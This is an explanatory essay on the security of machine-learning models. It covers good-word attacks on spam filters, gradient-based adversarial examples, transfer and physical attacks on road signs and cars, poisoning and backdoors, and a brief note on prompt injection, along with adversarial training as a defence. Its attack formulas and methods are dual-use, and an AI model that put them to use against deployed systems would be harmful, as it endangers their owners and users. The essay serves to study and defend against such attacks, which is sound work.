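# The security of machine-learning models: why they need defences beyond those for software and hardware

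## What is attacked when a machine-learning model is attacked?

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to data. Programmers write the procedure that does the fitting, but nobody writes the resulting function line by line. Mail providers use such models to block spam, and banks use them to catch fraud. The language models behind chatbots are much larger functions of the same general kind. An attacker can fool, corrupt or copy a model without finding a bug in the software that runs it, so the security of models is a subject of its own, which researchers call adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March of that year, limits the term to attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of these systems.

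### A spam filter as the example

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, attacked a kind of filter simple enough to follow by hand. It consists of a list of words, a number for each word, and a threshold. Words more common in spam have positive numbers, and words more common in ordinary mail have negative ones. The filter adds up the numbers for the words in a message and blocks the message if the sum exceeds the threshold. The numbers are the model's weights, and applying them to a new message is inference.

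Suppose a tiny spam filter gives "prize" a weight of +2, "free" +1, "meeting" −1.5 and "thanks" −1, and starts every message at −1. A message containing "prize" and "free" then scores s = −1 + 2 + 1 = 2. Logistic regression, a common version of the filter, turns this score into a probability of spam, p = 1/(1 + e^−s) = 0.88. The filter sends a message to the junk folder if p is above 0.5, which happens when the score is above zero.

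The weights come from training. If they all start at zero, p is 0.5 for every message, including the free-prize message, which a person has labelled as spam. The loss measures how wrong the model is on an example. For a spam message it is −ln p, which is 0.69 here and would be zero if p were 1. The gradient is the list of slopes showing how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. The slope for every word present is p − y, where y is 1 for spam and 0 for ordinary mail, so here it is −0.5. A negative slope means that raising the weight lowers the loss, so the training program raises the weights of "free" and "prize", and the starting value, by a small step, say a tenth of the slope, or 0.05 each. The score rises from 0 to 0.15, p rises to 0.54 and the loss falls to 0.62. The process then repeats with the next message. Lowd and Meek had 500,000 labelled messages from Hotmail, and their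 filters had just under 290,000 features, each with its own weight. A neural network has many layers of sums instead of one, but it is trained by the same routine of loss, gradient and small step.

If the spammer adds "thanks" and "meeting" to the free-prize message, the finished filter's score for it drops to −0.5 and p drops to 0.38, so the message reaches the inbox with its offer intact. This is called a good-word attack, and it also works on filters of realistic size. Lowd and Meek found that adding 150 words or fewer would get half of the currently blocked spam past either of the two filters they tested.

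The more accurate of the two spam filters was not clearly the safer one. When both were set to misclassify 10% of legitimate mail, it let through 31% less spam than the other, a naive Bayes filter. But its strongest "good word", the word that did most to make a message look legitimate, supplied 63% of what the median blocked message needed to get through, compared with 13% for the strongest good word in naive Bayes. Attackers who had to guess which words to add still found naive Bayes somewhat easier to beat, because guessing rarely finds the strongest words.

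### Code, hardware and learned function

The filter works only if three things go right. The code has to split the message into words, look up their weights and add them. The hardware has to store the weights and do the sums. The learned function, which is the mapping from messages to verdicts that the weights determine, has to match what the owner wants.

Code can have familiar kinds of bugs. For example, a malformed message might crash the routine that splits the text, and a patch would fix that. Attackers can also exploit the hardware. In a Rowhammer attack, an unprivileged program on the same machine exploits electrical disturbances between memory cells to infer secrets held in memory. In a side-channel attack, someone measures a by-product of the computation, such as its running time or electromagnetic emissions, to infer what the machine was computing.

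In the good-word attack, the code finds the right words, the memory returns the right weights, and the message gets through because −0.5 is the correct sum. An auditor who compared the program with its specification would find no fault, since the program correctly performs the sum and comparison that the specification requires. The failure is that the function does not match its owner's purpose, and no document states that purpose precisely enough to check the function against it. The closest thing to such a statement is the set of labelled examples, which is itself unreliable. Lowd and Meek note that users mislabel messages by accident or out of malice, or disagree about what counts as spam.

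Attackers can also steal a model through the hardware or software it runs on. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which researchers used Rowhammer to copy an image-recognition network, and other work that recovered simple networks from electromagnetic emissions. An attacker who breaks into a server and copies the weights file gets the whole model without exploiting any property of the learned function. The NIST taxonomy leaves attacks on the underlying platform to older taxonomies of computer security. That is a reasonable way to divide the literature, but it is less useful to a defender, who loses the model whichever kind of attack succeeds.

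### Where an attacker can reach, and what he knows

NIST's online glossary defines an *attack surface* as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. For the spam filter, these include the usual points, such as the administrator's login and the network connection. They also include every incoming email and the filter's verdicts, which a spammer can observe by opening an account and sending himself messages. The button with which users report spam is another such point if those reports feed the next round of training (the Hotmail labels came from volunteers among the users). The owner cannot close these last three points without giving up the product, since a spam filter has to accept mail from strangers, for example.

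How much each of these matters depends on who is attacking, so a threat model is needed. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018) defines one by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Knowledge is written as θ = (D, X, f, w): the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. Capability is the set of changes the attacker can make. For starting samples C, Φ(C) contains every altered version that still serves the attacker's purpose, and A(C′, θ) measures how well a given version C′ works. The best attack is the C′ in Φ(C) that maximises A. For a spammer, Φ excludes any rewriting that no longer sells the goods. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) had already treated that limit as a trade-off, in which the spammer alters a message only when he gains more by getting it through than he loses by altering it.

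An attacker who knows all of θ, and so has the weights, has white-box access, while one who can only send inputs and see outputs has black-box access. Many gray-box cases fall between the two. For instance, an attacker who knows the type of model but lacks its weights can collect similar data, train a stand-in, develop an attack on it and try that attack on the real target. Biggio and Roli caution that even a black-box attacker is never completely ignorant. Someone attacking a classifier of animal pictures, for example, already knows that it was trained on pictures of animals.

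The benefit of access to an attacker can be measured for the spam filter. Without any feedback, adding random dictionary words made a message look *more* like spam, and common words helped so little that a spammer would have needed about 850 of them or more. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), a review of such attacks, highlighted these failures. Words that were frequent in ordinary English but rare in spam worked far better. Against naive Bayes, about 112 words were enough when the attacker chose them by comparing Reuters news stories from 1987 with a public archive of spam. If the attacker could send test messages to the live filter, 30 words were enough against either filter. Secrecy therefore helped the defender, but not very much, since an outsider could get so far with an old news archive.

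Defenders still test against a white-box attacker, who knows the model's inner workings. Such an attacker is often unrealistic but represents the worst case. A defence that works only because the attacker lacks this knowledge may fail once the attacker gains it.

### The attacks along a model's life

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the stage at which they happen, the property they violate, and what the attacker knows and can do. They recognise two main stages, training and deployment. A finer division is useful for large generative models, because different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build products on it.

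Attacks on machine-learning models target the standard properties of computer security. An attack on integrity makes the model give answers that suit the attacker, such as letting their spam through. An attack on availability stops other people from relying on the system. An attack on confidentiality reveals either the model's weights or design, or the data behind it. Both count as "privacy" attacks in the taxonomy, following the custom of the field. For generative models, the taxonomy also includes misuse, in which someone, possibly an ordinary customer, gets around the owner's restrictions on the model's outputs.

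| Stage | Attack | What it harms |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Data poisoning: the attacker plants or alters training examples, sometimes to create a backdoor, a misbehaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input | Integrity, availability |
| Training | Model poisoning: the attacker tampers with the weights or the training code | Integrity, availability |
| Distribution | A supplier passes on a ready-made model with a backdoor inside | Integrity |
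| Distribution or use | Weight theft: an intruder copies the file of weights | Confidentiality |
| Use | Evasion: the attacker alters an input so that the model gives a wrong answer | Integrity |
| Use | Prompt injection: text in a language model's input overrides its operator's instructions | Any of the four |
| Use | Energy-latency attack: chosen inputs drive up the computation that each answer needs | Availability |
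| Use | Model extraction: the attacker rebuilds the model, or part of it, from its answers | Confidentiality |
| Use | Membership inference and data reconstruction: the attacker works out whose records were in the training data, or what they contained | Confidentiality |

The boundaries between these categories are not always firm. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) made a spam filter useless by controlling 1% of its training messages, which is an attack on availability. A more focused version of the attack stopped a chosen victim from receiving particular emails, and could equally be classed as an attack on integrity.

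One attack can also make another easier. Someone who has extracted a good copy of a model can study the copy with white-box access and then attack the original. For this reason, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) sorts attacks by direction, such as from data to model or from model to data, and treats them as parts of a loop. The survey also reports a case of the opposite effect, in which a backdoor made later extraction less effective. For a defender, the main consequence is that the copying of a model may lead to further damage.

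### Origins

The field grew out of work on spam filtering. Dalvi and colleagues (2004) described how spammers added "non-spam" words to their messages, and modelled filter and spammer as players in a game, each with complete knowledge of the other. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and showed how an attacker could probe a simple filter and learn enough to evade it. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, asked the question of machine learning in general and offered an early taxonomy of attacks. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, extended poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, to a widely used type of classifier. They assumed, as a worst case, that the attacker knows the training data.

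More complicated models are vulnerable too, although for a while it seemed that they might be safe. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2013 the builders of a detector for malicious PDF files attacked their own system as hard as they could and got 0.025% of the files past it. The builders put this down to the model's nonlinearity. Its score was not a plain weighted sum, so an attacker could not simply read off its weak points. This explanation was wrong, because an attacker can find the weak points of a nonlinear model from its gradient. Training uses the slope of the loss with respect to the *weights*, but one can equally compute the slope of the model's score with respect to the *input*, which shows how to change the input. Biggio's group used this gradient in 2013 to defeat nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks, and the builders of the PDF detector later used the same method to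 show that detectors like theirs were vulnerable. Also around 2013, Szegedy and colleagues, who were trying to see what image-recognition networks had learned, looked for the smallest change to a picture that would change the network's classification. They expected visible changes to the objects or the background, but found changes that people could hardly see.

Dalvi and colleagues also noted in 2004 that the only remedy for a beaten filter was to rebuild it by hand, again and again, with much human effort and expense. In Lowd and Meek's preliminary results, the most promising countermeasure was frequent retraining. Two decades later, Vassilev and colleagues write that cryptographers can often prove an algorithm secure under stated conditions, but that the learning algorithms in wide use have no comparable proofs. They add that many of the available mitigations are used because they appear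 to work, so a newly discovered attack could defeat them. A patch for a crashing mail parser removes the bug for good, but it is less clear what a defence achieves when the flaw is not in the code.

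## How does an attacker make a trained model give a wrong answer?

The spammer who evaded the filter with "thanks" and "meeting" chose each word by hand. An image classifier often takes in tens of thousands of numbers, one for each colour of each pixel, and hardly any of them matters much alone. The attacker therefore needs a systematic way to choose the changes, and can use the gradient with respect to the input.

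### The attacker's problem

Write x for the input, y for its correct label, w for the model's weights and L for the loss. The attacker wants a change d that solves

maximise L(w, x + d, y), with no feature changed by more than e.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats this attack as the counterpart of training, which adjusts w to make the loss small. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer, such as a speed limit in place of a stop sign, minimises the loss for that answer instead. The bound e only roughly captures whether a person would still recognise the input. A sticker on a road sign changes some pixels by far more than any such bound allows, yet drivers still recognise the sign.

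Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a one-step solution:

d = e × sign(∇ₓL(w, x, y)).

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The attacker adds e to each feature whose increase would raise the loss and subtracts e from the rest. The routine that computes gradients in training also computes this one, so the attack takes little computation.

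The stronger version takes many small steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + a × sign(∇ₓL(w, xₜ, y))].

The step size a is smaller than e. After each step, the projection Π returns any feature that has moved more than e from its original value to that limit. Repeating the step gains nothing against a linear model, whose slopes point the same way everywhere. In a neural network the slopes change as the input changes, so it helps to recalculate them. Mądry's group measured the difference on a network that they had hardened by training it on attacked images. The test pictures came from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and the attacks changed no brightness value by more than 8 on a scale of 255. The network classified 87.3% of the clean pictures correctly, 56.1% after the one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps and 45.8% after twenty.

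Such a search could still miss the worst change, since a network's loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the peaks it reached had very similar heights, with no outliers. This suggests that an attacker who relies on gradients would have trouble finding an isolated higher peak, though it doesn't rule out that one exists.

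### Why tiny changes add up

Suppose a linear classifier works like the spam filter but has 10,000 features, each with a weight of either 0.02 or −0.02. An input scores +1, which the logistic formula turns into 73% confidence in the correct class. The attacker can change each feature by at most 0.01. He lowers every feature that has a positive weight and raises every feature that has a negative one, so each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. Together, the 10,000 changes lower the score by 2, to −1, and confidence in the correct class falls to 27%.

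Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, so their typical effect on the score would be 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02, a hundredth of the attacker's. A model that copes well with noise can therefore still fail under attack. Networks that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on randomly disturbed images of handwritten digits still misclassified between 86% and 90% of attacked images.

In general the shift is e × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of features. No feature changes by more than e, however large n is, but the effect on the score grows with n. Pictures have many features, so image classifiers are vulnerable to this attack.

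Goodfellow's group tried the one-step attack on several models. It raised the error rate of a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network for all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers, and a network for CIFAR-10 misclassified 87.15%. The digit attacks moved each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, which is plainly visible but leaves the digits readable. In a demonstration on GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier, changing pixels by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record altered the answer.

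### Attacks without the weights

All of this assumes white-box access, because computing the gradient requires the weights. An attacker who can only send inputs can still estimate the gradient if the service returns confidence scores, by changing the input slightly and noting how the score changes. Testing 10,000 features one at a time would take about 10,000 queries for a single step, so practical methods vary many features together. If the service returns only a label, the attacker can start with an input that already gets the wrong label and move it gradually towards the picture he wants to disguise, discarding any step that brings back the right answer. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which an ordinary paying customer might send in a day.

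In a transfer attack, the attacker develops the attack on a substitute model and can avoid querying the target at all. This works because models trained for the same task often make the same mistakes, but much less well if the substitute is a poor match. The seven-step attack cut the accuracy of Mądry's hardened CIFAR-10 network to 50.0% when the attacker had the network's own weights. Images made on a second network trained in the same way cut it only to 64.2%, and images made on a copy with ordinary training left it at 86.0%, almost its accuracy on unaltered images. Attackers can improve the match by training the substitute on the target's answers or by attacking several substitutes at once.

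In known cases, these attacks have taken anywhere from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time, according to a 2020 vulnerability note from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws.

### Glasses, stickers and road signs

An attacker who prints a pattern for use in the physical world controls the pixels only indirectly, because a camera photographs the pattern from varying angles and in varying light, and loses the finest detail. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), a study of attacks on traffic signs, points out that physical changes therefore have to be much larger than digital ones. Attackers usually compensate by simulating the camera. They maximise the average loss over many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions, rather than the loss for one picture, so that the pattern does not depend on one set of conditions.

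In an early experiment, Sharif and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames that let the wearer escape a face-recognition system or pass as another person. Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on road signs and made a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. CERT/CC describes a March 2019 demonstration on a closed course, in which stickers on the road surface made a Tesla on Autopilot change lanes, and similar demonstrations from January 2020 that used projected images. Later researchers have fooled sign classifiers with shadows and laser light, according to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025).

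Most of the sign experiments attacked models that the researchers had trained or downloaded themselves. An exception is *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), which reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial car system in real driving conditions. The broadest test of commercial systems, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), gave a less alarming result. Wang, Xie and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years and drove them at 5 mph past doctored signs on an empty rooftop car park. They rebuilt three published sticker attacks meant to hide a sign, and made each on two substitute models. The four cars had five sign functions between them, which gave 30 combinations of attack, substitute model and sign function. The team ran each combination three times.

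| Sticker attack | Original paper, on the model it was made for | Original paper, transferred to another model | Combinations that worked on real cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, by Eykholt and colleagues | 63.5% | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 60.5% | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 98.8% | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Both successful combinations were against the stop-sign function of the same car, and in both the stickers worked every time. The other 28 combinations failed every time. FTE, which had the best laboratory results, never worked, even though its inventors had reported success against a commercial vehicle. Laboratory success rates were therefore a poor guide to which attack would work on which car. Success also meant only that the car failed to display the sign to its driver, not that it drove through a junction.

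Wang and colleagues suggest that part of the reason is memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove on. Three of the four cars still registered the sign when they passed the place where it had stood. To hide a sign from such a car, the stickers have to work at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are twenty independent moments and the stickers work 90% of the time at each, the sign stays hidden in only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of approaches. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to register a fake sign, because one detection is enough. A fake that succeeds 10% of the time at each of the twenty moments would get through in 88% of approaches.

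The arithmetic behind the argument about memory is correct, but the argument does not explain the results in the car park. All six attacks failed on the stop-sign function of the one car without this memory, and the car on which the stickers worked had it. Differences between the cars' models, which nobody outside the manufacturers can inspect, probably mattered more. Three runs per combination are also too few to detect an attack that works only occasionally.

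### Speech and pictures with text

Attacks on speech recognition have the same two versions. In the digital one, the attacker uploads an audio file. Carlini and Wagner showed that he can alter a recording very slightly so that the system transcribes it as any sentence he chooses. A single clip can also work on many recordings. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Shen, 2025) studies short clips that an attacker places before other people's speech. Earlier work had found that one such clip could make Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, end its transcript too early or produce none at all.

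Playing the sound aloud is harder, because the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone all distort the fine changes. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), which concerns systems that verify a speaker's identity, trains a network to imitate what playback does to a recording and builds the attack through it. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) notes that people can usually hear attacks that survive playback, and tries to make them quieter using full access to the target. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) changes an internal representation of the speech and turns the result back into sound, instead of adding a layer of noise. The resulting clips transferred between several recognisers, but *Beyond Waveform Robustness* leaves commercial services and thorough loudspeaker tests to future work.

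A black-box attacker, who cannot see the model's weights, can also make it give a wrong answer. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar systems, describes one such attack, Devil's Whisper, which combines a substitute model trained on the target's answers with a stronger speech recogniser whose weights the attacker has.

White-box attacks still succeed much more often than black-box attacks on models that read images and text together. *Answer It or Not?* (2026) reports average success above 92% on two open models, BLIP-2 and LLaVA, with full access, and substantially lower rates on models that its attack had not used. *ADVEDM* (2025) tested two methods for altering what such models report about chosen objects in a picture, with robots as the intended application. The methods' success rates fell by about 20% and 30% of their original values on commercial models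 such as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5.

Transfer is improving, though. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026), images made on a small open model spoiled the captions that larger closed models wrote. The new method raised the success rate from 52.7% to 67.7% on Claude 3.5 and from 58.7% to 67.5% on GPT-4o. The attacks had a modest goal, since any caption that no longer matched the picture well counted as a success. The rates are averages over a range of thresholds for a good match, so they depend on the range chosen. Both closed models date from 2024, but *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) extends such transfer tests to small GPT-5 models. An attacker who wants a language model to follow his instructions may not need gradients, since he can write the instructions into the picture, which is a form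 of prompt injection.

### Why adversarial examples exist

Szegedy and colleagues, who found adversarial examples in image networks, suspected that highly nonlinear functions leave small pockets of wrong answers scattered among the right ones. On this view, the pockets are everywhere, but an attacker has to hit one exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by moving an image further and further in the attack direction, and found that the wrong answers formed broad, continuous regions. Scattered pockets also cannot explain why different networks fail on the same inputs, or why logistic regression, which is linear, fails too.

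Goodfellow's explanation is the arithmetic of the 10,000 features. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easy to train, and tiny changes to the many inputs of a nearly linear function add up. The success of a single gradient step is evidence for this. So is the transfer of attacks between models, because models trained on similar data would end up with similar weights. When a deep network and a simple linear one both misread an attacked digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a gradient step finds adversarial examples even in networks with random weights, so a network can be vulnerable without learning anything from data.

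*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) argues that real networks are not linear between an image and its attacked version. Many networks consist of flat pieces joined at creases, so if the linear account were strictly true, the two images should lie on the same piece. They did not, and the path between them crossed more creases than a path in a random direction. This refutes the strict version of the account but is weaker evidence against a looser one, because the number of creases does not measure how sharply the slope changes at each, and a function with many slight bends can still be close to a straight line.

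Linearity also does not explain why training gives so much weight to patterns that people cannot see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, answer that those patterns predict the label. They define a feature as a function f of the input x, and write the label y as +1 or −1. A feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, and robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst small change to each x. Training rewards only usefulness, so a faint texture that goes with cats in the data is as good as whiskers, even though an attacker can reverse the texture without altering anything a person would notice.

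In their main experiment, they slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training picture so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training pictures look mislabelled, such as dogs marked "cat". They trained a fresh network on these pictures alone and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones. It got 63.3% right when they had picked the false classes at random and 43.7% when they had used a fixed rule, such as always choosing "cat" for dogs. Ordinary training gives 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%.

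The 43.7% figure is more convincing. Under the fixed rule, everything visible in the training pictures pointed to the wrong class, so a network that learned from visible shapes should have done worse than guessing. The invisible changes must have carried real information about the classes. Ilyas and colleagues also found that the network designs that learned most from such pictures were most easily fooled by attacks made on the original network, as one would expect if attacks transfer because networks share features.

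Critics accept the experiment but dispute what these features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if these features were as useful as natural ones, a network should learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of meaningful features, such as a dog's nose, rather than strange patterns in the data.

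A more recent explanation is that the concepts a network represents interfere with each other. Networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, a condition known as superposition. For example, ResNet-18, a common design, computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 numbers. The directions that represent different concepts therefore cannot all be at right angles. If two directions have an inner product of 0.2, raising one concept by 1 also raises the reading of the other by 0.2. Ordinary inputs activate few concepts at once, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can activate many concepts whose interference adds up.

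Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small artificial networks where they could calculate the best attack from the geometry. Attacks found by gradient search closely matched the predicted ones, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.92 (1 is a perfect match, and random changes scored 0). Transfer of attacks between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' internal geometries became more alike. Larger image classifiers showed the same pattern. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports supporting experiments on ResNet-18 and suggests that interference may be the primary cause. Stevinson and colleagues make the more limited claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for the weakness.

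These accounts are mostly compatible, since a network can pick up faint but predictive patterns, store them in too few dimensions and add up their effects almost linearly. But none of the accounts explains every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran built some that used no predictive features, did not transfer to other models and did not help train a new classifier. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights. Retraining the model from a new random start may remove a given blind spot, but may well introduce others. Retraining does not remove a predictive pattern from the data, so the new model will probably rely on it too.

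## Why do patching and code analysis not remove the flaw?

In March 2020 CERT/CC published vulnerability note VU#425163. Most such notes describe a flaw in a particular product, which its maker usually fixes with a patch. This one covers every neural network trained to classify things by gradient descent, the method that also set the spam filter's weights. According to CERT/CC, anyone who can influence the inputs to such a network can, with enough effort, make it give any label they choose. The note lists no vendors, and CERT/CC states that it knows of no specific practical solution.

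Gradient descent is probably not the root of the problem. The naive Bayes spam filter gets its weights from counting words, yet spammers could still evade it by adding words common in legitimate email. Networks with random weights also have adversarial examples before any training. A different training routine would therefore probably not help, and it is hard to say what else a patch should change.

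### Four levels of vulnerability

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) is a longer study of the problem and shares three of the note's four authors. It examines what would happen if security teams handled flaws in machine learning as they handle flaws in software. It distinguishes a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which reduces the harm but leaves the flaw in place. It also sorts vulnerabilities into four levels, from the most specific to the most abstract.

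| Level | Where the flaw is | Example | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | One installation | A system folder that every user can write to | The administrator changes the setting |
| Implementation | The code of one product | A memory error in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library | The developer patches the code |
| Protocol | Rules that many products follow | A flaw in Bluetooth | The standards body changes the rules, and every product follows |
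| Algorithm | The mathematical procedure | MD5, a method of fingerprinting files that can give two files the same fingerprint | Developers switch to another algorithm |

A flaw at one level passes down to everything built on it, so every program that relies on MD5 fingerprints inherits MD5's weakness. Spring and colleagues treat VU#425163 as a flaw at the top level.

Automatic tools work best at the two lower levels. A vulnerability scanner identifies the software on a machine and checks its version against a list of known flaws. If it finds version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server, for example, it reports a known vulnerability and the administrator installs a newer version. A code analyser searches a program's code for risky patterns, such as copying text into memory without checking its length. Either tool can catch an algorithm-level flaw if the algorithm has a recognisable name, since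 a search for "MD5" will find most programs that use it.

The same search for neural networks would flag every product that contains one, but it would not show which are easy to fool. How easily a model can be fooled depends on its weights, which a code analyser can treat only as a long file of numbers. The owner can instead measure robustness as researchers do, by attacking the model and counting how many attacks succeed. This method searches possible inputs rather than inspecting code, and if no attack succeeds, the attacks may only have been too weak. Spring and colleagues thought simple scans for these flaws were unlikely, partly because makers of commercial products rarely disclose which model or algorithm they use.

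Even if developers could detect the flaw perfectly, they could not fix it by editing code, because, as Spring and colleagues point out, researchers do not know "what lines of code to change". They compare the problem with floating-point arithmetic, the way computers handle fractions, whose well-known rounding errors can lead to vulnerabilities. Programmers can avoid those errors by following published rules, but nobody has published equivalent rules for training a secure network by gradient descent.

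Security teams also rank flaws by severity, often with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. CERT/CC left the score of VU#425163 blank, but Spring and colleagues worked one out as a thought experiment. Scorers have to assume a reasonable worst case, which here is an attacker who can act over a network, automate the attack, and succeed without an account or any action by a user. A fooled model can also change the behaviour of the car or robot around it, which CVSS counts as a wider scope. Wrong answers are a serious loss of integrity, and a crashed car is a serious loss of availability. The score is 10.0 even with no loss of confidentiality.

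Spring and colleagues thought this score was probably unreasonable, and suspected a problem with CVSS rather than a uniquely bad flaw. People use the same algorithm for many purposes, so the worst case has no natural limit. The CVSS formula would give the same flaw 5.3 in a spam filter, where it is just as easy to exploit but causes only a small loss of integrity and affects nothing else. The severity depends mostly on what the model controls, and a security team can find that out for its own systems without a score for the algorithm.

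### Adversarial training

CERT/CC recommends adversarial training, which it calls the only well-tested defence against this kind of attack. It looks for weights that keep the average loss small even after the worst allowed change to each input:

minimise over w the average of [maximum over d of L(w, x + d, y)], with no feature changed by more than e.

The attacker maximizes the loss inside the brackets, and training minimizes the result. The training program cannot find the exact maximum for a neural network, so it approximates it with a gradient attack. It attacks each image in a batch using the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. The next batch needs new attacks because the weights have changed.

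For a linear classifier, the inner problem does have an exact solution, which helps to explain the method's drawback. In the earlier example with 10,000 features and a score of +1, each feature contributed 0.0001 on average to the right answer, while the attacker could take away 0.0002. Under attack, these features favour the wrong answer on average, so adversarial training shrinks their weights towards zero. The attacker then has less to exploit, but the classifier also loses the weak evidence that those features gave on ordinary inputs.

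Adversarial training also takes far more computation than ordinary training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one with the common ten-step attack. Their best network for CIFAR-10, a task of sorting tiny pictures into ten classes, was trained on 300 million artificial images and needed more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

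Training against an attack that takes less computation can produce a network that only looks robust. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports on networks trained against the simple one-step attack, with changes to each pixel kept within the usual limit of 8 on the brightness scale of 255. They classified 84.89% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but none under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. A modified one-step method avoided this collapse and reached 42.43% under AutoAttack. The same networks scored 51.31% against a single 50-step attack, almost nine points higher solely because the test was different.

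RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to compare hardened networks on equal terms. Its CIFAR-10 results show real progress:

| Network | Correct on ordinary pictures | Correct under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry's group, published in 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best listed in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best listed in a 2026 comparison | 93.6% | 75.28% |

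The last row comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) and describes a 2024 network that uses *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that adjusts a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal signals. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead gives first place to the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, which reached 74%. On either ranking, the attacks still fool the best network on about a quarter of the pictures.

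Bunzel mainly studies how much accuracy hardened networks lose on unaltered pictures. Papers on robustness rarely measure this loss against a network with ordinary training. The most robust network gets 6.4% of unaltered pictures wrong, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary classifier. Across 98 hardened CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy on unaltered pictures was on average 12.0 points below that of the best ordinary classifier. Much of this gap reflects differences in design, so Bunzel also compared each network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, and the gap fell to 7.6 points. More than half of these matches were approximate, but the exact matches alone gave a similar gap of 7.9 points. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the exact matches gave a gap of 14.0 points. An owner who expects few attacks could easily lose more from these extra errors than from attacks.

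More computing power would improve robustness only slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. The ceiling is partly due to the test, since people in a small study also scored about 90% on the attacked pictures. The attack had changed some pictures so much that the original label no longer fitted, and no defence could or should recover those labels. However, these pictures do not account for the gap between 75% and 90%.

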